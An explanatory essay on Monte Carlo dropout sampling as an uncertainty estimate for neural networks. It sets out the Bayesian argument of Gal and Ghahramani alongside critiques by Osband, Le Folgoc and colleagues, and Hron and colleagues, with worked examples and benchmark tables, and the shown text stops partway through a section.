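# Does dropout sampling measure what a neural network does not know?

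## What dropout sampling is and what it is supposed to measure

Dropout sampling is a way to get an uncertainty estimate from an ordinary neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's predictions fit a set of examples. After training, the same input always gives the same output, and the output doesn't show whether the training examples included anything like that input. Dropout sampling runs the network on one input many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and treats variation among the outputs as a sign of what the network has not learned. Papers mostly call it Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout.

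A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), who proposed dropout sampling in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned against reading the largest of these probabilities as confidence, because a softmax can give a class a probability of almost 1 for an input far from all the training data. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of an image classifier that misread a picture as a stone wall with 87.63% certainty. A system that passes its doubtful cases to a person therefore needs another way to identify them.

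### Dropout in training

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training sample that do not recur in new data. Hinton and Srivastava (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, switched off a random half of the units on each training case so that no unit could depend on particular other units. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, described the method in full. For each training example, every unit is switched off with probability p, the dropout rate. The remaining units make the prediction, and training adjusts only their weights. The next example uses a new random selection. (Both this paper and Gal and Ghahramani's use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so p in their formulas is 1 − p here.) Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop 20% of the inputs and 50% of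 the units inside the network. On a standard set of handwritten digits, dropout cut the error rate from about 1.60% to 1.35%.

A network with n units contains 2ⁿ "thinned" networks, one for each pattern of units on and off, and they all share the same weights. Most of them are never run on a training example. Dropout is usually turned off after training. All units then stay on, and each unit's outgoing weights are multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of dropping a unit, so that one pass approximates the average over the thinned networks.

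Suppose two units feed one output, contributing 6 and 2 when they are on, and p is 0.5. The four thinned networks give 8, 6, 2 and 0, which average to 4. Halving the weights gives the same average in a single pass, 3 + 1 = 4, but doesn't show that the four outputs ranged from 0 to 8. In a deep network, the single pass only approximates the average.

### The sampling procedure

Dropout sampling keeps that discarded information. It works on any network whose training included dropout, without retraining:

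1. Leave dropout on, at the same rate as in training.
2. Feed in the same input T times, switching off a new random set of units for each pass.
3. Average the T outputs. The average is the prediction.
4. Measure how far apart the T outputs lie. This is the spread.

In regression, where the output is a quantity such as a distance, the spread is the variance of the T outputs. For the toy network, the variance is 10 if every pattern occurs equally often, a standard deviation of about 3.2 around a prediction of 4. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant for measurement noise, so the total predicted variance stays above zero even when every pass gives the same output.

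The number of passes depends on how much computation is available. More passes estimate the disagreement more precisely, but the value they converge to depends on the weights, the input and p, so extra passes add no information about the world. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used 50 passes at a dropout rate of 0.2. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses 30 passes at a rate of 0.3 and applies dropout at only one point, just before the network's final stage. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel and so need take no extra time, provided the hardware has enough capacity. Kendall and Gal ran short of memory with a large image network, and report that 50 samples often made it 50 times slower.

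### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and would go away with the right information. More data cannot remove the uncertainty about the coin, which is called aleatoric because it comes from noise in the outcome itself.

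A single prediction can involve both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who does not know that a coin is fair might estimate its chance of heads from past tosses. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.16 after 10 tosses and about 0.016 after 1,000. This uncertainty is epistemic, because more data reduce it. The next toss, scored as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, has a variance of 0.25 however many tosses came before, so that uncertainty is aleatoric.

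The spread is supposed to track only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may not matter when a system must answer at once. It starts to matter when the system can refuse to answer, wait, or collect more data. The boundary between epistemic uncertainty and irreducible noise also depends on what is measured. Two classes that overlap on one measurement can separate cleanly once a second is added, which shows that the apparent noise was due to missing information.

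### Prior, posterior and what the passes stand for

The intended reason why switching off units at random should reveal a lack of knowledge comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the network's weights as uncertain. Before any data arrive, a probability distribution called the prior describes the weights, often with a bell curve around zero for each one. Updating the prior on the training data gives the posterior, which assigns more probability to sets of weights that explain the data well and less to the others. With little data, many different sets of weights remain plausible and may disagree about a new input, whereas few remain plausible with a lot of data.

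To predict, a Bayesian averages over all of them. The result is the posterior predictive distribution,

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw,$$

where D is the training data, w the weights, x the new input and y its label. In words: take every possible set of weights, look at its prediction, and count it in proportion to its posterior probability.

Nobody can compute this integral for a network of realistic size. Dropout sampling therefore draws thinned networks instead of drawing from the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani justify this substitution through variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. If the substitution is good, the T passes are a sample of the networks that remain plausible given the data, so their disagreement is epistemic uncertainty. Much of the later dispute is about whether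 the substitution is good.

### Splitting the entropy

In classification each pass gives a list of probabilities, and the usual yardstick is entropy, H = −Σ q log q, summed over the classes with q the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes and natural logarithms it peaks at about 0.693, in units called nats, the convention that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) follows when it computes entropies from random samples of a network's weights. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, set out how to divide it:

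entropy of the averaged prediction = expected entropy + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the single passes, and it serves as the aleatoric part. Mutual information is the remainder, and it is the usual measure of spread for classification. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. The paper calls the quantity fundamentally Bayesian because it makes sense only if the parameters are random.

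Here is the split for two passes and two classes. The first column gives the probability of class one on each pass.

| Two passes | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

All three average to 0.5, so they have the same total uncertainty, and the averaged prediction alone can't distinguish them. With 0.9 and 0.1, each thinned network gives a fairly definite answer but the answers conflict, so more than half of the total counts as epistemic. With 0.5 and 0.5, the networks agree completely that both outcomes are equally likely, so all of it counts as aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote a comparison with weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure of an estimate of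 20%.

In the bottom row, the passes disagree about which class is likelier, yet the score is almost zero. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports a similar criticism, that mutual information stays low when the sampled predictions are distinct but individually vague. It seems debatable how serious this is, since 0.6 and 0.4 are not very different forecasts, but a low score doesn't mean the passes agree on the answer.

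Some researchers use the variance of the probabilities across passes. Smith and Gal show that this variance is, up to a constant, the first term of a series expansion of the mutual information. In the top row that term is 0.32, while the full mutual information is 0.368. In the bottom row the two are practically equal. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* prefers mutual information because variance is high near a prediction of 0.5 whether or not the passes agree. That objection applies to the variance of the yes-or-no outcome, which depends only on the averaged prediction, and not to the variance across passes, which is zero in the middle row because the passes agree there.

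Mutual information cannot exceed the total entropy. If there are two classes and the averaged prediction puts 0.99 on one of them, the mutual information is at most 0.056 nats, whether or not the prediction is correct. Smith and Gal raise this limit in connection with adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make a network fail. The methods for making them tend to push the predicted probabilities to an extreme, which lowers the entropy and therefore the maximum disagreement that can be measured.

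### What a measure of ignorance should do

If the spread of the sampled predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, it should shrink as relevant data accumulate and be larger where data are absent. We can test both behaviours without settling any philosophical questions.

Kendall and Gal tested whether the epistemic variance from dropout sampling falls with more training data and rises on unfamiliar images. They trained networks to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph, using a quarter, half and all of one dataset. As the training data increased, the epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while a separate estimate of the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. For the network trained on the full dataset, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 on indoor photographs from an unrelated dataset. These figures are averages over all the pixels of a test set, so they don't show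 how well the variance identifies individual bad predictions. The 4.87 is also lower than the 7.73 that the network trained on a quarter of the data produced on familiar images, so a threshold for detecting unfamiliar images with one network may not work for another.

The word "relevant" matters more than it may seem to. Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, built a small counterexample. Somebody tosses a fair coin and hides the result. Inputs come in two types. Labels for type A are random and have nothing to do with the hidden coin, while the label for type B is always whatever the coin showed. Every training example is of type A, and the question is about type B. A million examples later, the answer is still a fifty-fifty guess, and the mutual information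 between the hidden coin and the answer is still 0.693 nats. One labelled example of type B brings it to zero. (No quantity of English newspapers will settle what "kichwa" means, either.)

Mutual information therefore classes this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, while the "more data" definition counts none of it as epistemic if "more data" means more of the same data. Young resolves the conflict by specifying which data are meant. The difference also matters in less artificial cases. In a noisy version of the example where one training input in a thousand is of type B, a few hundred examples give almost no benefit. Dropout sampling has therefore not failed if its spread stays flat as irrelevant data are added. A fair test has to add relevant examples.

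Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty an endless supply of new data would remove, because the calculation relies on the model's own predictions of those data. Even in simple models where they could do the Bayesian calculation exactly, the estimate was often poor when the training set was small. Dropout sampling adds a further approximation because it does not compute the posterior exactly.

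### Where the views part

The two main alternatives to dropout sampling for estimating what a network does not know are deep ensembles and Laplace approximations. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starts, and the spread is how much their predictions disagree. A Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a width set by the curvature of the loss there.

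Opinions on what dropout sampling measures fall into roughly three camps. Gal and Ghahramani hold that it is approximate Bayesian inference, which would explain what the spread means and why it should behave like epistemic uncertainty. Critics doubt that the random patterns resemble a posterior closely enough for this, and argue that the disagreement need not shrink with more data or grow where data are missing. One reason for suspicion, listed by Gillis and Trappenberg, is that the dropout rate controls both how strongly training restrains the network and how large the reported uncertainty is. A third camp would rather start from a decision and the consequences of getting it wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues want research on methods to be guided more by usefulness in concrete decision problems than by accuracy of approximation in the abstract.

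The first two camps disagree about how close the thinned networks come to a posterior and how the spread of their predictions changes as data arrive or run out. Derivations and experiments can check both points. The third camp disagrees with the other two about how much the answers matter if the score sorts cases well enough for the decision at hand.

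## The case that dropout sampling is approximate Bayesian inference

Gal and Ghahramani argue that anyone who trains a network with dropout and a penalty on large weights is already doing variational inference. If they are right, the trained weights describe an approximate posterior, and each dropout pass uses one sample from it. Gal's *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) gives the fullest version of the argument.

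### The approximating distribution

Variational inference begins with the choice of a family of distributions that is easy to sample from. Call one member of the family q(w), where w stands for all the weights of the network. In Gal and Ghahramani's family, the weight matrix of layer i is

$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

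Here M_i is a matrix of numbers that training adjusts, and diag(z_i) is a diagonal matrix of random zeros and ones. Multiplying M_i by diag(z_i) sets each column of M_i to zero with probability p, the dropout rate. Column j holds all the weights through which unit j acts on the next layer, so setting it to zero switches unit j off. Running the network with weights drawn from q is therefore the same as running a dropout pass.

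If the two units in the toy network, which contributed 6 and 2, each output 1, then M is the single row (6, 2). At a dropout rate of 0.5, q gives a probability of one quarter to each of (6, 2), (6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Training can change the 6 and the 2, but it cannot turn q into, say, a bell curve around 6.

Each sample of the weights defines one function over all inputs. In a post about the thesis, Gal points out that this affects how to plot the results. Using the same mask (a pattern of units on and off) for all inputs gives a smooth curve, which is a single function drawn from the approximate posterior, while using a new mask for every input gives a jagged line that jumps between functions. Both methods estimate the same mean and variance at a given input, but new masks give slightly less noisy estimates.

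### From the variational objective to the dropout loss

The next step is to fit q to the posterior. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under q, of the logarithm of the ratio between q and the other distribution. It is zero only if the two are the same. Nobody can compute the posterior, so nobody can compute this divergence directly, but a standard identity gets round the problem:

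$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) = \log p(D) - \Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\log p(D \mid w) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)\Big]$$

The log evidence, log p(D), is the log-probability of the training data under the model as a whole. It does not depend on q, so raising the bracket lowers the divergence by the same amount. Statisticians call the bracket the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term, the expected log-likelihood, is higher when the sampled weights fit the data. The second term subtracts a penalty for moving q away from the prior.

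Three substitutions turn the ELBO into the loss that people minimise when they train with dropout.

First, suppose each measured value y is the network's output f plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/τ. The negative log-likelihood of one example is then the squared error (y − f)² multiplied by τ/2, plus a constant.

The second concerns the average over q. The expected log-likelihood is a sum of N terms, one per training example, and each term averages over every pattern of units on and off. Sampling one random pattern, or mask, per example gives an unbiased estimate of that average. Training repeats the estimate many times with new masks, so the errors tend to cancel. Ordinary dropout training already uses one random mask per example.

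The third concerns the penalty. If the prior on every weight is a bell curve around zero with variance 1/ℓ², the KL divergence from the prior is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) \approx \sum_i \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2}\,\|M_i\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

where ‖M_i‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M_i. The factor 1 − p is there because each column is present only that fraction of the time.

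Now flip the sign of the ELBO, so that smaller is better, and divide by Nτ. Leaving out constants, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(y_n - f_{\hat w_n}(x_n)\big)^2 + \sum_i \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2N\tau}\,\|M_i\|^2,$$

with ŵ_n the weights left by the mask for example n. The standard dropout loss has the same first term, and its second term is λ Σ‖M_i‖², where λ is the weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights. If λ equals the fraction in the formula, the two losses have the same gradients, and training on either leads to the same weights. Classification works in the same way: the usual softmax loss is already a negative log-likelihood, and τ is set to 1.

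### What the settings mean

Solving for τ gives an identity that connects the Bayesian quantities with the settings an engineer chooses:

$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2N\lambda}$$

| Symbol | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Noise precision | 1/τ is the assumed variance of the measurement noise, the constant that the method adds to the spread |
| ℓ | Prior length-scale, in the same units as the inputs | A long length-scale means small weights and smooth functions, a short one means erratic functions |
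| p | Dropout rate | A higher rate lowers τ if the rest stays fixed |
| λ | Weight decay | A stronger penalty goes with a belief in noisier data or smoother functions |
| N | Number of training examples | More examples call for a weaker penalty per example |

For example, 1,000 examples, a dropout rate of 0.1, a length-scale of 1 and a weight decay of 0.000045 give τ = 10, which means a noise variance of 0.1. Doubling the amount of data without changing the weight decay lowers τ to 5 and doubles the assumed noise variance, even though the data are no noisier. Halving the weight decay brings τ back to 10.

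Gal describes the usual practice as searching for the weight decay with the lowest error on held-out data and then calculating τ from it. The calculation also needs the length-scale, which the user either sets from a belief about how fast the function varies or searches for. One equation can't determine both τ and the length-scale, so the reported noise level is only as reliable as the choice of length-scale. Many software packages leave out the factor of one half in the squared error, and with those the 2 in the identity has to be removed.

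### The deep Gaussian process and the KL condition

The 2015 paper presents its result as inference in a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. A covariance function sets how closely the values at two inputs should agree. A deep Gaussian process stacks such processes, so that the output of one is the input of the next.

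The link to networks runs through the covariance function. Gal and Ghahramani define it as an average, over all random weights w and offsets b, of the product of a unit's responses to the two inputs:

$$K(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\,\sigma(w^\top x + b)\,\sigma(w^\top x' + b)\,dw\,db,$$

where σ is the unit's response function, or non-linearity. They then replace the integral with an average over a finite number of random draws, and each draw becomes one hidden unit. A layer of 1,024 units thus stands for a 1,024-term approximation of the covariance function.

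Gal and Ghahramani claim that a network of any depth and with any non-linearity, with dropout before every layer of weights, is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" of the deep Gaussian process. Two approximations separate the network from the exact posterior of that process: the number of units is finite, and the form of q is restricted. Their 2015 conference poster makes the stronger claim that dropout networks "are identical to variational inference in Gaussian processes". Later users have treated the result as settled mathematics. *A Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network-based Generalized Linear Model* (2022), for instance, restates the equivalence and concludes that obtaining the uncertainty takes no more computation than an ordinary network.

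Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, derive the dropout loss directly from a network with a prior on its weights, without using a Gaussian process. They wanted to cover convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image and do not necessarily correspond to any Gaussian process. This derivation depends on the form of q and on the approximation of the KL term.

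Gal states that the gradient of the KL term with respect to the learned matrices must equal Nτ times the gradient of the weight-decay penalty. With a Gaussian prior, this holds only approximately. For each column, q puts all its probability on two points, the learned column and zero, whereas the prior spreads its probability smoothly and gives any single point none, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. Gal therefore replaces each point with a very narrow Gaussian of fixed width. In a layer with many units, the two Gaussians hardly overlap, and the divergence reduces to the squared-weight penalty plus terms that do not involve the learned weights.

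Those extra terms drop out of the gradient, so they don't affect training. They do affect the value of the ELBO, which falls without limit as the width shrinks to zero. Gal offers a repair: a prior that covers only the numbers a computer can represent, with probability proportional to exp(−ℓ²‖w‖²/2). For a column m the divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2}\,\|m\|^2 - H(p) + \text{constant},$$

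where H(p) is the entropy of a single on-or-off draw and the constant does not depend on m or p. The gradient condition now holds exactly. Whether either version of the KL term is legitimate is one of the main points in dispute with the critics.

Gal writes of choosing the form of q in order to recover dropout. The thesis partly defends this choice by using a "spike and slab" prior, under which a unit's outgoing weights are all exactly zero with some probability and otherwise come from a wide Gaussian. Gal derives, with some approximation, the best q for this prior, and the result mixes a point at zero with a Gaussian near a learned value. Narrowing that Gaussian gives two spikes, as in dropout. But the probability of zero then depends on the data and tends towards 1, so the derivation supports the shape of q without justifying a fixed dropout rate such as 0.5.

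### The carbon dioxide experiment

Gal and Ghahramani first looked at the spread on carbon dioxide concentrations in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, which are easy to plot as a curve. They centred and rescaled the dataset of about 200 points. They trained networks with 4 or 5 hidden layers of 1,024 units at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2, then used them to predict concentrations far beyond the end of the training period. Some networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Others used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1.

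None of the models continued the periodic pattern in the data. At a marked point far from the data, the network with dropout turned off predicted zero, with no indication of uncertainty. A Gaussian process with a common smooth covariance function made an equally poor prediction, but with a wide band of uncertainty. Dropout sampling on the same ReLU network also gave a poor prediction with a wide band, which widened further with distance from the data. With tanh units the band stayed bounded, and the plot shows it at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. The plots used 1,000 passes, but 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

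They explain that tanh saturates and ReLU does not, so the two correspond to different covariance functions and therefore to different prior beliefs. On this view, a bounded uncertainty band follows from the prior and is not a malfunction. A Gaussian process's uncertainty far from the data also depends on its covariance function, and the user has to pick a suitable one. This position is consistent, but if the band's growth depends on the type of unit, a wide band far from the data partly reflects the architecture. Somebody who picked tanh for unrelated reasons has then unknowingly picked a prior belief about distant inputs.

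Gal later found the same contrast on a noisy artificial dataset, using four different forms of the approximating distribution q, among them dropout and a separate Gaussian for each weight. Uncertainty grew far from the data under all four forms with ReLU units but under none with tanh or sigmoid units, whose output also levels off, so the non-linearity seemed to matter more than the form of q.

The carbon dioxide networks also seem to be evidence against the suspicion that the uncertainty estimate depends only on the dropout rate. For tanh networks, a rate of 0.1 gave a smaller spread than 0.2 early in training, but by the end the two spreads were almost indistinguishable. Gal and Ghahramani took this as a sign that both were converging on the mean and uncertainty of the underlying Gaussian process. The result may not generalise, since Gal remarks in his thesis that lower rates do reduce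 the predictive uncertainty for a network of fixed size.

They illustrated classification with a network trained on handwritten digits. They showed it twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last, and ran 100 passes on each. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the images labelled 5, the probability of a class could be close to 1 on some passes yet range almost from 0 to 1 across all 100. One would want to send such cases to a person. They noted, though, that by the end of the sequence the network had become very confident in the wrong label, 7.

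### The regression benchmarks

Plots of single curves can't show whether the predicted uncertainties are the right size. To test this, Gal and Ghahramani used ten regression datasets and a test procedure from Hernández-Lobato and Adams, whose own method, probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), was one of the two competitors. The other was an earlier variational method by Graves, which fits a separate Gaussian to every weight. The networks were small, mostly with a single layer of 50 units, and the dropout rates were only 0.05 and 0.005. Gal and Ghahramani chose τ with an automatic search that scored candidate values on held-out data.

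The main measure was the test log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the true outcome. It falls when a model is confidently wrong and also when its uncertainty is needlessly wide. Root mean square error (RMSE) measures only the accuracy of the prediction. The table shows results for five of the ten datasets. The standard errors come from Gal's thesis because those in the original paper were too large by a factor of 4.5.

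| Dataset | RMSE, PBP | RMSE, dropout | Log-likelihood, Graves | Log-likelihood, PBP | Log-likelihood, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.01 ± 0.18 | 2.97 ± 0.19 | −2.90 ± 0.07 | −2.57 ± 0.09 | −2.46 ± 0.06 |
| Concrete strength | 5.67 ± 0.09 | 5.23 ± 0.12 | −3.39 ± 0.02 | −3.16 ± 0.02 | −3.04 ± 0.02 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.80 ± 0.05 | 1.66 ± 0.04 | −2.39 ± 0.03 | −2.04 ± 0.02 | −1.99 ± 0.02 |
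| Protein structure | 4.73 ± 0.01 | 4.36 ± 0.01 | −2.99 ± 0.01 | −2.97 ± 0.00 | −2.89 ± 0.00 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.11 ± 0.09 | −3.43 ± 0.16 | −1.63 ± 0.02 | −1.55 ± 0.03 |

Although dropout was not designed to measure uncertainty, it had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets and the best or joint best RMSE on all but the yacht data. Its lead over PBP was about the size of the standard errors on Boston housing, but much larger on concrete and protein.

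It is less clear how much of dropout's lead over PBP was due to the spread of its predictions. When the Boston experiment was repeated with a dropout rate of zero, the log-likelihood was −2.59. That network has no spread, only a constant noise term, but it nearly matched PBP. Dropout improved the score by 0.13, and part of that came from more accurate predictions. The results also depended heavily on training and architecture. Gal reports that on the energy data, ten times as much training raised dropout's log-likelihood from −1.99 to −1.72, and a second hidden layer gave −1.48. Both gains were larger than dropout's lead over PBP on that dataset, which had been 0.05.

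Gal also reports a larger comparison by Bui and colleagues, which included Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method whose samples approach the true posterior if it runs for long enough. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best on average. Another sampling method, which needs less computation, did better than dropout on five datasets and worse on the other five. Both sampling methods took much longer to run than dropout.

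### Every practical posterior is approximate

Those run times are central to the case for dropout sampling. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size, so the fair comparison is between dropout and other approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs gradients over the entire dataset and does not scale to large datasets. Using a separate Gaussian for every weight doubles the number of parameters, and Gal and Ghahramani note that a leading method of this kind only matched the predictive performance of ordinary dropout. Dropout adds no parameters, leaves training unchanged, and works on networks that are already trained. Gal believes engineers will not adopt a method that fails on large models or forces them to redesign what they have, however sound its theory.

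The Bayesian reading has also led to practical advice. Engineers had mostly avoided dropout after convolutional layers because it made test results worse. Gal and Ghahramani traced this to the single pass with rescaled weights, which approximates the average over thinned networks badly in that setting. When they averaged 50 dropout passes with the same trained weights, the network did better than all the alternatives they tried on two image datasets. Gal found no such gain on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with many more classes. The same averaging also follows from the older view of dropout as an average over many networks, so this success supports averaging more than it supports the Bayesian reading.

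The spread of a network's predictions can vary between inputs even when the dropout rate is fixed. Gal answers the objection that a fixed rate injects the same amount of randomness everywhere, whatever the network has learned, by distinguishing the variance of the weights from the variance of the predictions. Later layers transform the randomness from earlier ones, and training shapes that transformation, so the same dropout rate can produce a large spread at one input and almost none at another. This shows that the spread can vary in the right way, but not that training makes it do so.

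Gal concedes that the uncertainty is not calibrated. Its size need not match how often the network is wrong, and its scale can differ between datasets. Gal suggests ranking a new input's spread against the spreads on held-out data. Variational inference also tends to underestimate uncertainty, because the KL divergence from the approximation q to the posterior is large if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but much less so if q misses regions that the posterior covers. In a test on solar irradiance data with missing stretches, dropout sampling widened its uncertainty band in the gaps, but Gal judged the band considerably too narrow. Gal still concludes that this underestimation does not seem to be a real concern in practice, which is hard to reconcile with that example.

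Unlike a rule of thumb, this view supplies an objective. If dropout is variational inference, the ELBO measures how good the approximation is, and one can in principle use it to choose settings such as the dropout rate. In Gal's tests, rates with a higher ELBO also had better test log-likelihoods when τ was 20 or 50, but not when it was 10. One explanation Gal considers is that the dropout rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation. Changing the rate would then change the evidence that the ELBO bounds, so a higher ELBO would no longer mean a closer match to the same posterior.

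## The case that it is not a Bayesian posterior

Ian Osband raised an early objection in a 2016 workshop note, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. A posterior depends on the data, but the randomness in dropout sampling comes from a rate that an engineer picks. Osband uses "risk" for aleatoric uncertainty and "uncertainty" for epistemic, and argues that the spread of the sampled predictions is closer to risk, because the noise is added deliberately and learning more doesn't remove it.

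Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrected an error in the note's derivation and kept its conclusion. Their example is a network that takes no input and only estimates an average. It has d units, and each unit that is on adds the same learned amount θ to the estimate. At a dropout rate of p, the passes have mean μ = d(1 − p)θ and standard deviation σ = θ√(dp(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other removes θ, the only quantity that training adjusts:

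$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{d\,(1-p)}}$$

With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, the ratio of the spread to the average is 0.1. A network trained on temperature readings that average 20 °C gives a spread of about 2 degrees. The same readings in kelvin average 293 and give a spread of about 29 degrees. Neither the number of readings nor the scatter among them affects the result. Verdoja (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, also concludes that the dropout rate and the size of the network set the variance, which grows with the square of the value to be estimated.

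This result is also evidence against calling the spread "risk". Aleatoric uncertainty would vary with the scatter of the readings, but the spread here does not depend on it. In this network, the spread measures how much the estimate changes when some units are dropped.

The example is very simple. If the network also had an adjustable constant that dropout didn't affect, training would put the whole average into that constant and the spread would vanish, regardless of the number of readings. Gal defended fixed dropout rates by arguing that training determines how much of the injected noise reaches the output at each input, and a network without inputs can't be used to test that. However, Osband and colleagues also show, more generally, that training any network on several copies of the same dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged.

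### A finite set of networks

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) starts from the shape of the approximating distribution. In the toy network, all the probability sits on four weight settings, which are the learned point (6, 2) and the points (6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Statisticians call such points point masses. With ten weights there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

Le Folgoc and colleagues tested this on a regression problem where the true curve was a weighted sum of ten evenly spaced bumps, with the weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. The training data were points on this curve plus Gaussian noise of known size. The exact posterior for such a model is a Gaussian with a known formula, so they could measure the KL divergence from it to each approximation. None of the 1,024 dropout curves was the true one. The divergence was infinite for dropout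 and for a single trained network, and between 0.84 and 4.25 for five Gaussian approximations.

More flexible Gaussian approximations didn't always score better. A separate Gaussian for each weight scored 3.19, better than two versions that also model some of the correlations between weights. The most flexible version scored 0.84 even though it could in principle have matched the posterior exactly, so some of the differences probably reflect imperfect optimisation.

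Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that dropout assigns the true model a probability of zero. A Gaussian also assigns zero probability to any single point, but it gives some probability to every small region around the true weights, whereas dropout gives none to a region that contains none of its points. The infinite divergence alone does not make dropout un-Bayesian, because a set of 1,024 draws from the exact posterior, treated as a distribution in its own right, would have the same infinite divergence. However, more draws from the exact posterior would approximate it increasingly well, while more dropout passes only sample the same 1,024 points again.

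The position of the points seems to be the more serious problem. Ten learned numbers determine all 1,024 points, because the other 1,023 are the learned point with one or more coordinates set to zero. Training therefore cannot move each point independently to where the posterior probability is high. If the posterior has a single peak, dropout still gives many, and if it has several, dropout has no way to place a point on each. Dropout also usually leaves the network's constant offsets, called biases, fixed because setting them to zero at random makes little sense, so its samples show no uncertainty about them.

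Le Folgoc and colleagues also suggest a different reading of the method, in which every weight has a random switch that is a second unknown alongside the weight's value. The assumption that many switches are off is a sparsity prior, a prior belief that many weights are exactly zero. Training then finds one best value for each weight, with no uncertainty around it, and leaves the switches at their prior probabilities, whereas a Bayesian would update both on the data. On this reading, all the variation among the passes comes from switches whose probabilities were never updated on the data, which is a more exact version of Osband's complaint. It also means that dropout changes the model instead of approximating the posterior of the original one.

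### The undefined divergence

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a problem in the variational objective, the ELBO, which contains the KL divergence from the approximation q to the prior. That divergence exists only if q gives zero probability to every set of weights to which the prior gives zero probability. Dropout violates this condition because q puts all its probability on single points, to which a Gaussian prior gives zero probability. The two distributions are therefore singular with respect to each other.

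Many textbooks set the divergence to infinity in this case, while Hron and colleagues call it undefined. Either way, no setting of the weights gives a lower divergence than any other, so there is nothing to minimise. The same problem affects the divergence from q to the posterior.

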